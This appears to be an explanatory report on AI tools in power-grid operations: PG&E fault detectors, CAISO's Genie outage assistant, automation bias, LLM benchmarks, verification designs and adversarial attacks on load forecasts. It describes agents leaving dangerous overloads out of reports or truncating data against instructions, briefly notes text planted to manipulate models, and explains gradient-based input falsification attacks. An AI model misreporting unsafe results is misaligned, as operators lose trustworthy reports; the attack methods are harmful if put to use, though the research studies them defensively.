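The "benefits" include prevented fires, shorter patrols, better records of what caused an outage and, for SmartDetect, the discovery of 41 cases of electricity theft. A fire counts as prevented if PG&E's analysts judged that it would probably have started had nobody repaired the part. SmartDetect's lead is partly due to its much wider coverage, so the table does not show that it is the better detector. PG&E considers it too early to compare the costs and benefits of these systems.

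DFA has spread much more slowly than PG&E expected. In 2021 the company had it on seven circuits, was adding 50, and anticipated another 600 over three years, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *California Utility Boosts Use of Texas A&M Wildfire Prevention Tool* (2021). At the end of 2025 it had 112 monitors, one per circuit, or about a sixth of the 657 circuits anticipated. EFD needs many sensors per circuit. At the end of 2024, PG&E had 203 EFD sensors on eight circuits, covering 654 miles, while 96 DFA monitors covered 12,063 miles.

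The best evidence for early fault detection (EFD) is a count of 35 findings, only one of which already had a maintenance tag, PG&E's record of a known defect. So EFD finds damage that inspectors had not recorded. PG&E's promotional film *Early Fault Detection Line Sensors Proactively Mitigate Hazards on the Grid* shows a crew finding a wire with only one strand of its steel core unbroken. But neither the film nor the count shows how many alerts crews had to check to get these results.

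The monitor's reviews also omit that number. Their sections on continuous monitoring do not give the total number of alerts from DFA or EFD, the number of false alarms, or the number of failures on monitored lines that produced no alert. They report that 94 alerts from the two systems had improved reliability by July 2025, but this counts only successes. Without the other figures, nobody outside the company can calculate precision or recall. PG&E did give a total for Gridscope, which produced 611 alerts by the end of 2024. Ten of them, fewer than one in 60, flagged conditions that could have started a fire, the danger for which PG&E had bought the sensors. Many of the other alerts were informative, so they were not all false alarms.

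PG&E's wildfire plans commit it to more of these tools. T&D World's *PG&E Submits 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* lists EFD and Gridscope among the plan's new technologies, and PG&E's *2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Overview* includes downed conductor detection among its operational measures. The state approved the plan in February 2026, and the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation* (2026) highlights machine-learning models of equipment health, which PG&E intends to use to repair or replace parts before they fail. Under an earlier plan, PG&E had until the end of 2025 to study whether EFD and DFA could reliably supplement field inspections. The monitor's May 2026 discussion of the sensors does not mention a result.

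PG&E said in 2025 that, with the sensors covering less than 1,000 miles, it would need several fire seasons to establish a statistically meaningful reduction in fires. That mileage cannot include DFA, which already covered 12 times as much.

### Why most alerts about rare defects are false

Precision falls as defects become rarer. If one reading in 10,000 comes from a defect, a detector with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones per million readings. Its precision is then about 1 percent.

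Before an alert, the odds of a defect are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.99/0.01 = 99, so there is about 1 real defect for every 101 false alarms. For half of a single detector's alerts to be real, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

The utility can instead wait for a second signal before sending a crew, as PG&E did when it compared DFA's reports with smart-meter data. If the second signal is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it multiplies the odds of a real fault by 99 again. The table shows this case and two less favourable ones for the same million readings.

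| Rule for sending a crew | Real alerts, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two equally good, independent detectors | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| A weaker second signal (80% recall, 5% false alarms) | 79 | 500 | 14% |
| Two good detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | 1,090 | 8% |

The last row is probably the most realistic of the four. Switching a capacitor or starting a large motor disturbs the current at the substation and the voltage at nearby meters at the same time, so both systems may raise an alarm over something harmless. Repeated alerts from one detector can also have a harmless cause. Hundreds of episodes from one clamp are unlikely to be random noise, but they could come from minor damage that sparks harmlessly for years.

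Waiting for a second signal to confirm an alert means missing some real defects. Russell describes a failing switch in a rural substation that DFA detected while smart meters showed nothing, even when the utility queried them after the alert. A rule that required both signals would have left the switch in place. It is safer to use the second signal to decide which alerts to check first, as long as someone eventually checks the others.

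### Finding parts in photographs

Low base rates are less of a problem when the software looks for something common. Three types of wire connector caused 65 percent of connector fires between 2021 and 2024, but PG&E has no record of which connectors are on its poles. It uses an image model, Waldo, to find the three types in photographs from aerial inspections. By early 2026, Waldo had processed about 300,000 poles and flagged high-risk connectors at about 160,000 locations. In PG&E's tests, its precision was between 79 and 94 percent, depending on the connector type. If that holds across the network, roughly 10,000 to 34,000 of those locations were flagged incorrectly, which is tolerable for deciding where to clear vegetation first. The monitor gives no recall figure, so the number of risky connectors Waldo missed is unknown.

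Cracks and other defects are much rarer than connectors, and PG&E is still testing whether image models can find them. It has tried about 230 models from 14 vendors on its own pictures, and says any such tool would assist inspectors rather than replace them. Managers from three other American utilities took a similar view on a 2026 conference panel moderated by a co-founder of the inspection-software company Buzz Solutions. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that the panellists want people to validate the output, and want to know why a model flagged a part before they send a crew. Erin Henley of Duquesne Light put "repeatability over accuracy", because consistent results give field staff confidence. Consistency may build trust in practice, but a model can also consistently overlook the same kind of crack. The article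 gives no error rates.

### What false alarms cost

PG&E values 158,000 minutes of saved troubleshooter time at about $0.7 million, or $266 an hour. If each alert takes one person two hours to check, checking alerts from the single detector in the example above takes about 204 hours, or $54,000, for every real defect found. With two independent detectors, this falls to about four hours, or $1,100. Spending $54,000 might still be worthwhile to prevent a large fire, but few utilities have the staff for that much checking, and PG&E's monitoring department has only about 20 people.

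A false alarm is far more expensive when it cuts the power automatically. PG&E's downed conductor detection caused 360 outages in 2024. The company concluded that 55 had probably prevented a fire, but it attributed 44 percent, or about 158, to its own activities. It had earlier explained that most outages in that category were "nuisance trips" caused by faulty algorithms in the devices. In the first seven months of 2025, the average fast-trip outage affected 780 customers for 141 minutes. A nuisance trip of that size adds up to 110,000 customer-minutes, or about $366,000 at the $3.33 a minute that PG&E uses, a value the regulator is reviewing. PG&E has been updating the software, and in 2025 the number of trips fell to 217, of which 45 probably prevented a fire. Milder weather may account for some of the decline.

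Correct alerts can also overwhelm a repair programme. When PG&E began inspecting more poles by drone, it found many old fuses that had lost some of their arc-extinguishing liquid. Inspectors issued about 6,800 orders in 2023 and 2024 to replace them within 90 days, and PG&E found that this work might be delaying repairs of more dangerous defects. In August 2024 it extended the usual deadline to a year and cleared vegetation around the poles where a fire would do the most harm.

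False alarms also erode crews' trust in the alerts, which is harder to measure in dollars. A crew that finds nothing cannot easily tell whether the alarm was false or the crew missed a fault, and each false alarm makes the next one seem more likely to be false. PG&E has caused fires by restoring power to a line after a patrol missed a fault. This happened twice in 2021, seven times in 2024 and nine times in the first half of 2025. In one case, fog had hidden a piece of bark on the wires.

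## The California grid operator's assistant for reviewing outages

To a grid operator, an outage is any period when a line, transformer or generator is out of service, and most outages are planned. An owner who wants to repair a transformer submits a request, and the grid operator's reviewers check that the rest of the network can run without it. At the California ISO (CAISO), a language-model assistant called Genie now helps with this work. Open Access Technology International (OATI), a Minnesota company that already supplied CAISO with other software, developed Genie.

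The main account of Genie in use comes from its vendor, OATI. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), written by an OATI senior vice president, reports on a panel that OATI convened and moderated at the July 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society in Montreal. Gopakumar Gopinathan of the California ISO presented the deployment, so the figures are the operator's, as reported by OATI.

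### What the reviewers have to check

The California ISO reviews outages well beyond its own network because its RC West service is the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, responsible for spotting problems that cross the boundaries between grids. According to Khuhro, RC West receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing them takes about 40 analyst-hours per outage day, or roughly three and a half minutes per new request.

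Outage requests that are harmless on their own can conflict. In the Seattle example, one of three parallel lines is already out of service. A request to take out a second may look routine, but it would overload the third. A list of 3,000 active outages contains about 4.5 million pairs, and reviewers have to find the few that conflict, since nearly all involve equipment too far apart to interact.

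Reviewers also have to catch mistakes in the outage requests. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the California ISO's own description of the project, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security, where every entry needs checking. The market software and the reliability studies use the data in each request. If a request gives the wrong line or date, the studies will test the wrong network.

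Before Genie, staff did much of this by reading outage reports. *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California's Electric Grid*, a San Diego Union-Tribune article reprinted by Industry Insider, describes grid managers going through the next day's outages at about six every evening, looking for keywords and calculating how each outage would affect supply. An OATI vice president told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Slashdot's *California Set To Become First US State To Manage Power Outages*, that several departments read the same reports for different keywords.

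### What Genie's agents do

Genie consists of several agents, which are programs built on language models. Each agent handles one kind of task, and an orchestrator passes work and information between them.

Every night, the Workflow Agent checks how each of the next day's outages is modelled and how it may affect the market, compares it with past outages and searches its text for keywords. It then writes a report that flags anomalies. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes early versions of these functions. One agent used the California ISO's own dictionary of operational terms to interpret requests, including their free-form notes. Another looked for past outages with similar equipment, locations and procedures. For instance, if every earlier outage of a transformer also took out the breaker beside it, a request that omits the breaker might be worth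 flagging so that the reviewer can decide whether the omission is a mistake.

The Advisor Agent answers questions about operating procedures and past outages. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Khuhro's example is "Which outages impact COI?" A general chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance, but Genie interprets it as the California-Oregon Intertie, a group of lines between the two states. A reviewer can check the answer against the cited passage, but the citation doesn't show whether the search missed another relevant document.

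The Recon Agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff when changing conditions raise a reliability concern. Khuhro does not explain how the agent determines which outages are critical. He also mentions "autonomous agents" that combine analysis, monitoring and advice, and that an event or the orchestrator can trigger without anyone asking a question. Staff see the results through a chatbot, the nightly reports and a map of each area's spare capacity.

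All of these outputs are advisory. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in 2025 that operators would make the final decision, and Khuhro reports that reviewers still do, and that they can see the evidence for each recommendation. Some planned outages also need a control-room operator's verbal approval on the day, before work starts. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026), a February slide deck that does not mention Genie, announces a clearer rule on when this approval is required.

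The California ISO sorts its uses of AI into three tiers. "Embed" covers low-risk tools that help staff with general work and finding information. The ISO's earlier post *Artificial intelligence exploring its use in grid modernization* describes possible uses of generative AI in human resources, legal affairs and finance, which would fit this tier. "Specialize" covers AI that uses operational data inside existing tools, and "Customize" covers models and agents built around the operator's own data and workflows. Genie fits partly in both of these tiers, since it works inside the outage-management software and OATI tailored it to the California ISO. The tiers describe how closely a tool fits the operator's work, which doesn't reliably indicate how much damage an error could do. A general staff chatbot that misquotes a switching procedure could do more harm than a custom report with a bad summary.

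### From pilot to production

OATI announced the pilot in July 2025. By then, according to Latitude Media, the company had met more than 200 California ISO staff to learn how they worked, and had written synthetic test cases for the models. Staff were testing four agents one at a time, which makes it easier to trace an error to its source. The first measure of success was to be the total time staff spent reviewing outages, but the California ISO was still working out how long reviews took without Genie.

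OATI hoped to have the pilot running inside the outage-management software by December 2025, but Industry Insider expected it in early 2026. Industry Insider also reported that the California ISO would set the criteria for success. Gopinathan told MIT Technology Review that the operator might automate more functions if Genie proved reliable, and that a few rounds of testing should show when to call it successful.

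The California ISO's documents describe Genie more cautiously than the vendor's do. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan called it a prototype and said its benefits depended on "performance targets", which they did not state. Any wider use would need testing, review and executive approval. At the end of the year, the chief executive's summary, *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025), still called it a pilot and gave no results. The programme for *Here, at last* (DISTRIBUTECH, 2026), an OATI-sponsored conference session on 3 February 2026, described Genie as "being developed" with the California ISO. By July, Khuhro reported that it was live in production. The claim that Genie is in production therefore rests on his account, since the press reports date from the start of the pilot, before there were results to examine.

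### What the eight minutes measure

Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before reviewers start work. The pilot set out to save staff time, however, and he gives no figure for reviews with Genie to compare with the 40 hours. A drop to 35 hours would save little, while a drop to five would save a great deal but mean that reviewers were relying heavily on Genie. He does report that looking up a procedure or a network diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes.

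Neither Khuhro nor the California ISO's accounts of the project give an error rate for Genie's flags and answers, the number of conflicts it has missed, or how often reviewers have overridden it. The override rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because a 99 percent acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations are very good or that reviewers have stopped checking them.

### How people review a machine's advice

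An audience member in Montreal asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the model's output with that of classical methods and validating the model separately for each use and each area. The panel also recommended keeping people in the loop as a "second line of defense". How well that defence works depends on how people behave once they have an automated aid.

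Psychologists call the main danger automation bias. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss things the machine did not point out (errors of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges, which were always accurate. Some students also had a computer, usually right, that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without one. Some also followed wrong recommendations from the computer that the gauges contradicted.

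Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did so in 82 and 46 percent of cases, respectively.

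Neither experiment involved grid staff, but operators in a grid control room have made a serious error of omission. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning. The official US-Canadian investigation found that for more than an hour nobody in the control room understood that the computer systems had failed. Operators relied on alarms to alert them to trouble, and they received none while lines were failing. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people, though the alarm failure was only one of its causes.

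The flight-simulator figures show how a good aid can make the overall result worse. Suppose that reviewers working alone miss 3 percent of problems, and that with an aid they miss 41 percent of the problems it fails to flag. If the aid misses 10 percent of problems and the reviewers act correctly on every flag, together they miss 4.1 percent. The aid helps only if it misses fewer than about 7 percent. Outage reviewers may well miss more than 3 percent unaided, since they read hundreds of similar requests. If they miss 10 percent alone and the 41 percent stays the same, an aid that misses up to 24 percent would still help. Nobody can tell whether the California ISO is better off with Genie without knowing Genie's miss rate and the reviewers' own.

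### Why a missing flag is harder to catch

A reviewer can catch a mistaken flag from Genie in a few minutes by opening the request and checking the stated reason. But a request with a problem Genie missed looks like every other unflagged request, so the only sure way to find it is to review all of them without relying on Genie.

Suppose Genie flags 30 of 500 requests and misses one serious conflict among the other 470. At three and a half minutes per request, a reviewer would need less than two hours to check the flagged requests and about 27 hours to check the rest. Most of the time Genie could save would come from skipping the unflagged requests, but a reviewer who checked them might have found the conflict.

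Reviewers could save time by checking only a random sample of the unflagged requests. Checking fifty a day would take about three hours and have an 11 percent chance of including the missed conflict. This is a weak safeguard on any one day, but over time it would measure the miss rate, provided that the reviewers work without seeing Genie's report. If Genie misses one conflict a day, the samples should include about 11 of these conflicts in 100 days. The California ISO could also insert requests with known errors into a training copy of the system, to test the reviewers and Genie together. It could start with OATI's synthetic test cases, although Latitude Media describes them only as a way to validate the models.

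The grid operator also has checks that don't depend on anyone reading the request. RC West's contingency analysis solves more than 10,000 cases in every real-time run, and a separate tool looks for problems a day ahead. These can reveal an overload that both Genie and the reviewer missed, as long as the outage data is correct. If a request names the wrong line, the day-ahead study will model that line as out of service, and the mistake may not show until a crew switches off the correct one, when the control-room operator may have only minutes to respond.

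## How often language models err on power-system tasks, and which checks catch it

The published accounts of Genie give no error rate, but researchers have tested language models on power-system questions. In a 2024 study in *Joule*, Majumder and colleagues worked with engineers from a Houston utility and a Midwestern grid operator to explore what GPT models could do for the power sector. Le Xie, the study's corresponding author, called the models a "co-pilot" and "not a pilot yet", according to Harvard's engineering school. Several groups have since measured how often the models are wrong.

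### EPRI's benchmark

In December 2025, EPRI released results from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The American Public Power Association reports that 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, using public sources that included EPRI's own reports. The models first answered multiple-choice questions without web search, then again with it. In the last phase, EPRI rewrote some of the questions to require a short written answer.

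EPRI Journal (2026) describes the grading as automated, using an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, with optional expert review for difficult or high-stakes answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. For free text, researchers usually have a second language model compare the answer with the expert's, so the open-ended scores may include some grading errors.

The table gives the scores from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Medium questions count twice and hard ones three times, and each score is the median of three runs.

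| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with web search | Open-ended with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025 version) | 84% | 88% | 63% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025 version) | 88% | 88% | 52% |

Scores fell by about 27 points on average when the questions had no answer options. Lucky guesses explain only a little of this drop. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 84 percent of them and picks at random on the rest will score 88 percent, so guessing adds four points. The options probably also help models recognise an answer they would not have produced, or rule out the others. If the questions EPRI rewrote were harder than the rest, that could also explain some of the drop. Control-room operators don't give the assistant answer options, so the open-ended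 scores are the better guide to its use there.

The hardest questions were those written for specialists. EPRI's *How Accurate Are Today’s Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the top models scored between 46 and 71 percent on them. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports 63 percent for GPT-5 and 46 to 59 percent for the others. The lowest score is the same in both, but the highest differs, possibly because they count different models or runs.

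Web search added between zero and four points to the multiple-choice scores in the November slides, and EPRI's December announcement reported a gain of 2 to 4 percent. That is small for questions drawn from public sources, though the models had little room to improve. It is also weak evidence about how much searching a utility's own manuals would help, since most of those are not on the web.

All four models date from 2025. EPRI adds newer models to *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub* as it tests them, and the hub still lists the weaker performance on open-ended questions among its main findings.

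### Questions about a particular network

EPRI's benchmark mostly tests general knowledge of the industry, but an assistant that suggests switching operations also has to reason about a specific network in a particular state. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested this with 200 handwritten questions, 40 in each of five categories. Ten models answered without search, code or any other tool. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and initially agreed on 98 percent.

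| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-27B | Average of ten models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculate a quantity or find the best option | 60% | 52.5% | 55% | 31% |
| Say what is connected to what | 70% | 52.5% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Find every violated limit | 62.5% | 32.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Judge whether a stated assumption holds | 87.5% | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Recognise whether there is enough information | 87.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 59% |

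The averages are low partly because most of the ten models are small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Utilities like open-weight models because they can keep their data inside the company. On EPRI's multiple-choice questions, the best open-weight models scored about 81 percent, close to the proprietary ones. But on the questions by Chowdhury and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 scored 21.5 percent overall, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.4. A utility that picks a small model to keep its data private may give up much more accuracy than a multiple-choice score suggests.

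These figures go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.1 on finding violated limits, the task closest to contingency analysis. Each score comes from a single attempt at 40 questions, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way, but a 30-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

When a question lacked the information needed for an answer, the ten models responded correctly only 41 percent of the time. In one trick question, a report of doubtful reliability suggests that the loss of a line has cut off part of the network, and the question asks how much emergency generation that part needs. A model that accepts the report will calculate an amount even though that part may not be cut off. Chowdhury and colleagues did not tell the models to challenge assumptions or say when information was missing. A utility could add such an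 instruction, which might improve the results.

These percentages count every wrong answer, including arithmetic slips, on questions the researchers made difficult on purpose. The researchers also withheld the tools that a utility would normally provide, so the percentages don't show how often a working assistant would hallucinate.

### Errors that software rejects and errors that look right

At the Montreal panel where CAISO presented Genie, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, described errors language models make with grid data. Khuhro reports that the models invent data classes (categories of object in a database, such as breakers or transformers) and ignore instructions, for example by answering in the wrong query language. Khuhro's account gives no rate for either error.

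A query in the wrong language fails at once, and the program can prompt the model to try again. A query that uses an invented class can be more dangerous. Suppose a model queries a database for everything in the class "OverloadedLine", which does not exist. Some databases return an error message, but others return an empty list, which the assistant may report as "there are no overloaded lines".

A real procedure for the wrong substation is harder to notice. If an operator asks how to isolate transformer 2 at Northfield and the assistant returns the steps for transformer 2 at Northgate, the answer will look right, but the breaker numbers will belong to another site.

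Unit errors can look just as plausible. A line's rating is often in megavolt-amperes, which include reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. A line with 100 megawatts and 48 megavars of reactive power carries √(100² + 48²), or about 111 megavolt-amperes. If its rating is 105 megavolt-amperes, it is overloaded by about 6 percent, but an assistant that ignores the units and compares 100 with 105 will report that the line is within its limit.

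Stale data can cause errors even when a model repeats its source accurately. If a database still lists a breaker as closed an hour after a crew opened it, even a model that never hallucinates will report the wrong position. PNNL therefore wants the data supply itself to guarantee that its data is current for any assistant that works in real time.

### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval with citations, which Genie's Advisor Agent uses, is the simplest of the common checks. Before showing the answer, a program can also confirm that each cited document exists and contains any words the model quotes from it. If the reader then looks at the cited passage, these checks should expose a procedure the model has made up, because no document contains it.

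Checking the citation may not catch the mix-up between Northfield and Northgate. Many search systems rank passages by similarity of meaning, so two procedures that differ only in the site name and breaker numbers will get nearly the same score. The citation will then lead to a genuine document that supports every step, but for the wrong site. A safer design removes superseded versions and all documents for other equipment before ranking the rest. Citations also don't protect against documents that contain text written to manipulate the model.

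In *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled when they had to analyse several together. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. Errors accumulate across devices, so a model that reads each device's data correctly 95 percent of the time will read all the data in a five-device question correctly only 77 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

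*GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a PNNL tool that answers questions about past heatwaves and cold snaps. GPT-4.1 turns each question into a database query that staff can read. The software runs the query, and a conventional program draws a map from the results. The researchers asked 64 questions covering 16 regions and checked every query by hand. All 64 queries were correct, but one map was wrong.

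For that map, the database had returned the right counties, but the model cut the list short while passing it to the mapping program. The missing counties made a cold snap look smaller than it was. The prompt included an instruction never to shorten the list. One way to prevent this would be to send the rows straight from the database to the map, so that the model can't drop any.

A perfect score on 64 queries is also limited evidence of reliability. A model with a true error rate of 4.6 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 64 independent trials. The questions followed only two templates, which closely matched examples in the model's instructions, and informal tests with other kinds of question gave mixed results.

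The PNNL report defines the worst event as the one with the highest peak temperature. That makes sense for heatwaves, but applied literally to cold snaps, it could select one of the mildest. Staff who read the query would miss this problem unless they also questioned the definition.

EPRI recommends that utilities test retrieval separately from the model and start with tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, such as drafting and summarising. EPRI used Microsoft Copilot to draft the EPRI Journal article that gives this advice, and an EPRI expert edited and fact-checked the draft.

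### Leaving the calculations to a solver

Some numbers, such as the flow on a line after another one fails, appear in no document, so citations don't help with them. To calculate them, the assistant can call a conventional solver of the kind engineers use for power-flow studies. *GridMind*, by Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) of Argonne National Laboratory, applies language-model agents to contingency analysis and to AC optimal power flow, which looks for the cheapest generator settings within the network's limits.

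When a language model is paired with a power-flow solver, the language model first turns the operator's question into a structured request that specifies the network model, the equipment and the type of study. Software checks that the equipment exists and the units are right. The solver calculates the flows, and ordinary code compares them with the equipment's ratings. The language model then explains the result. Ideally, code inserts the numbers into the explanation so that the language model cannot mistype them.

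PNNL's design adds a shared vocabulary, the Common Information Model, so the agents, solvers and databases all describe each piece of equipment the same way. A program can check a request against this vocabulary and reject it before it reaches the database if it names a class that doesn't exist. The agents call the solvers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to other software.

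The solver removes most arithmetic errors. Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 repeated feedback from a power-flow solver in one experiment and verified network layouts in another, and report significant improvements in both. But if the model requests the wrong calculation, the solver will still return a precise result. In *Grid-Mind* (2026), an unrelated project with a similar name, an agent built on DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool 84 percent of the time in tests on 50 scenarios.

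The agent can also leave a dangerous overload out of its report after the calculation, so the operator may not learn of it. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in studies where several pieces of equipment may fail at once. A network with 200 lines has 19,900 possible pairs of failures, so the agent gets a limited number of simulations and must choose which cases to run. A hidden program then recalculates the physics. The benchmark scores the dangerous cases the agent found separately from those it reported, and penalises the agent for calling an unsafe case safe.

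Two EPRI tools show how much these designs still depend on the language model. Raphson, an assistant for grid studies, drafts a plan for an engineer to approve before it runs simulations, so the engineer may notice if the plan doesn't match the request. aLLarMa answers questions about alarms and keeps operational data separate from the language model. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) claims that the tool's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" but gives no test results. Separating the data could well prevent invented alarms in the tool's tables, but the language model also writes an explanation beside each table, which could still be wrong.

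### Simulating an action before showing it

A proposed action can be unsafe even when the calculation behind it is correct. The third check, used in the eGridGPT design, tests the action in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that software keeps up to date with live measurements. eGridGPT comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL). NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes the aim as a chatbot that can understand power-system information, process large amounts of it quickly and be trustworthy enough to help control-room operators.

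The digital twin starts from the latest estimate of the grid's state. It simulates the proposed switching in order, recalculates flows and voltages after each step, and compares them with their limits. A fuller check also runs contingency analysis on the new layout to see whether the grid could survive the next failure. The software rejects an action that fails or prompts the language model for another. The operator still decides whether to carry out an action that passes, which fits official advice not to let language models make safety decisions.

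A simulation covers only what its developers have put into it, which may not include a crew working on the line, a rule that requires another company's consent, or a switch that sticks. It also cannot show that the assistant has misread the original problem. With tools such as SEA-IT, NLR's alarm tool, a switching plan can pass every simulation and still respond to the wrong alarm.

An invented example shows what the check catches and what it can miss. Power station A sends 300 megawatts to city C over two direct circuits, each rated at 250 megawatts, and a longer route through substation B, which has no customers. All the lines have the same impedance. The route through B has two lines in series, so it has twice the impedance of each direct circuit and carries half as much power.

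This morning a crew opened direct circuit 2 for repairs. The remaining direct circuit now carries 200 megawatts and the route through B carries 100. Line B–C, which is part of that route, is rated at 90 megawatts, so it is overloaded by 11 percent. The assistant responds to the alarm by proposing to open line A–B, which would stop the flow through B.

| Line | Rating | Flow now | After opening A–B, true layout | After opening A–B, outdated layout |
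| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–C, circuit 1 | 250 MW | 200 MW | 300 MW | 150 MW |
| A–C, circuit 2 | 250 MW | Open | Open | 150 MW |
| B–C | 90 MW | 100 MW | 0 | 0 |

With the true layout, the proposal fails the power-flow check. Opening A–B would clear the overload on B–C, but all 300 megawatts would then flow through circuit 1, exceeding its rating by 20 percent. The operator could instead move 30 megawatts of generation from A to plants near C. The remaining 270 megawatts would split into 180 on the direct circuit and 90 through B, which is exactly B–C's limit. The check only rules out the bad proposal, so the assistant or the operator has to come up with the alternative.

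The twin may still show circuit 2 as closed if the crew opened it by hand and nobody updated its position. The simulation would then split the 300 megawatts between two direct circuits, 150 on each, and the action would pass comfortably. If the operator accepted the proposal, circuit 1 would be overloaded within moments, even though the language model had invented nothing and the solver had made no arithmetic error.

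Contingency analysis would catch this mistake because one of its cases has circuit 2 open, as it already is on the real grid, and circuit 1 then carries 300 megawatts. But if the outdated layout showed three direct circuits and crews had since opened two of them, an analysis that removes one line at a time would still pass the action.

Testing first whether the twin can reproduce the grid's present state is easier and more direct. Before any switching, with both direct circuits closed, the twin calculates a flow of 60 megawatts on line B–C, but the sensor on that line reads 100. A gap that large should block the proposal until someone finds the cause.

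## Experiments that falsify the inputs of wind and demand forecasts

The digital twin in the last example had an outdated layout because nobody had recorded a switch's new position. An attacker can also feed a tool false data. Forecasting models are an obvious target because much of their input comes from weather services outside the utility. Researchers ran all the experiments below on their own computers, using mostly real demand and weather data but simulated grids.

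### How an attacker finds a damaging change

Write the model's inputs as a list of numbers *x*, such as the temperature at each hour, and its forecast as *f*(*x*). The attacker looks for a list of changes *d* that solves this problem:

maximise |*f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*)|, with no single change in *d* larger than *e*

The bound *e* keeps each false value close enough to the true one to escape notice. An attacker who wants an error in one direction instead minimizes or maximizes *f*(*x* + *d*).

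The model's gradient is a list of slopes, one per input, each giving the change in the forecast per unit of change in that input. An attacker uses these slopes to decide how to change the inputs. If a higher temperature at 3 pm raises the forecast, an attacker who wants a lower forecast reduces that temperature. In a neural network, the slopes change as the inputs change, so the attacker changes the inputs slightly, recalculates the slopes and repeats, pulling back any value that exceeds the bound. This method, projected gradient descent, is the standard white-box attack in these experiments. A black-box attacker can estimate each slope by querying the forecaster twice, once with the input slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered.

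In an example with invented numbers, a demand forecast rises by 400 megawatts per degree Celsius on a hot afternoon. If an attacker lowers the temperature input by one degree, the forecast falls by 400 megawatts and the operator schedules 400 megawatts too little generation. An operator with 1,500 megawatts of reserve can cover the gap, but has only 1,100 left for everything else. An operator whose reserve is 3 percent of an 8,000-megawatt demand, or 240 megawatts, is 160 megawatts short even if nothing else goes wrong.

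An unaltered weather forecast that is one degree too cool would do the same harm. But an attacker can choose the day and combine many small changes in a pattern that ordinary forecast errors would almost never produce.

### False temperatures in Swiss demand forecasts

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss demand a day ahead. They used hourly data from January 2015 to May 2017, including past demand, the calendar, and temperatures for cities such as Zurich and Basel from an online weather service. The attacker could change only the temperatures, by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 Celsius) in the main test, and did not know the models' parameters.

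The experiments included two black-box attacks. In "learn and attack", the attacker trains a substitute model on historical data, uses its slopes to choose false temperatures, and hopes that they will also mislead the real forecaster. In "gradient estimation", the attacker queries the real forecaster to estimate the slopes. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

| Model | Untouched data | Learn and attack | Gradient estimation |
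| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
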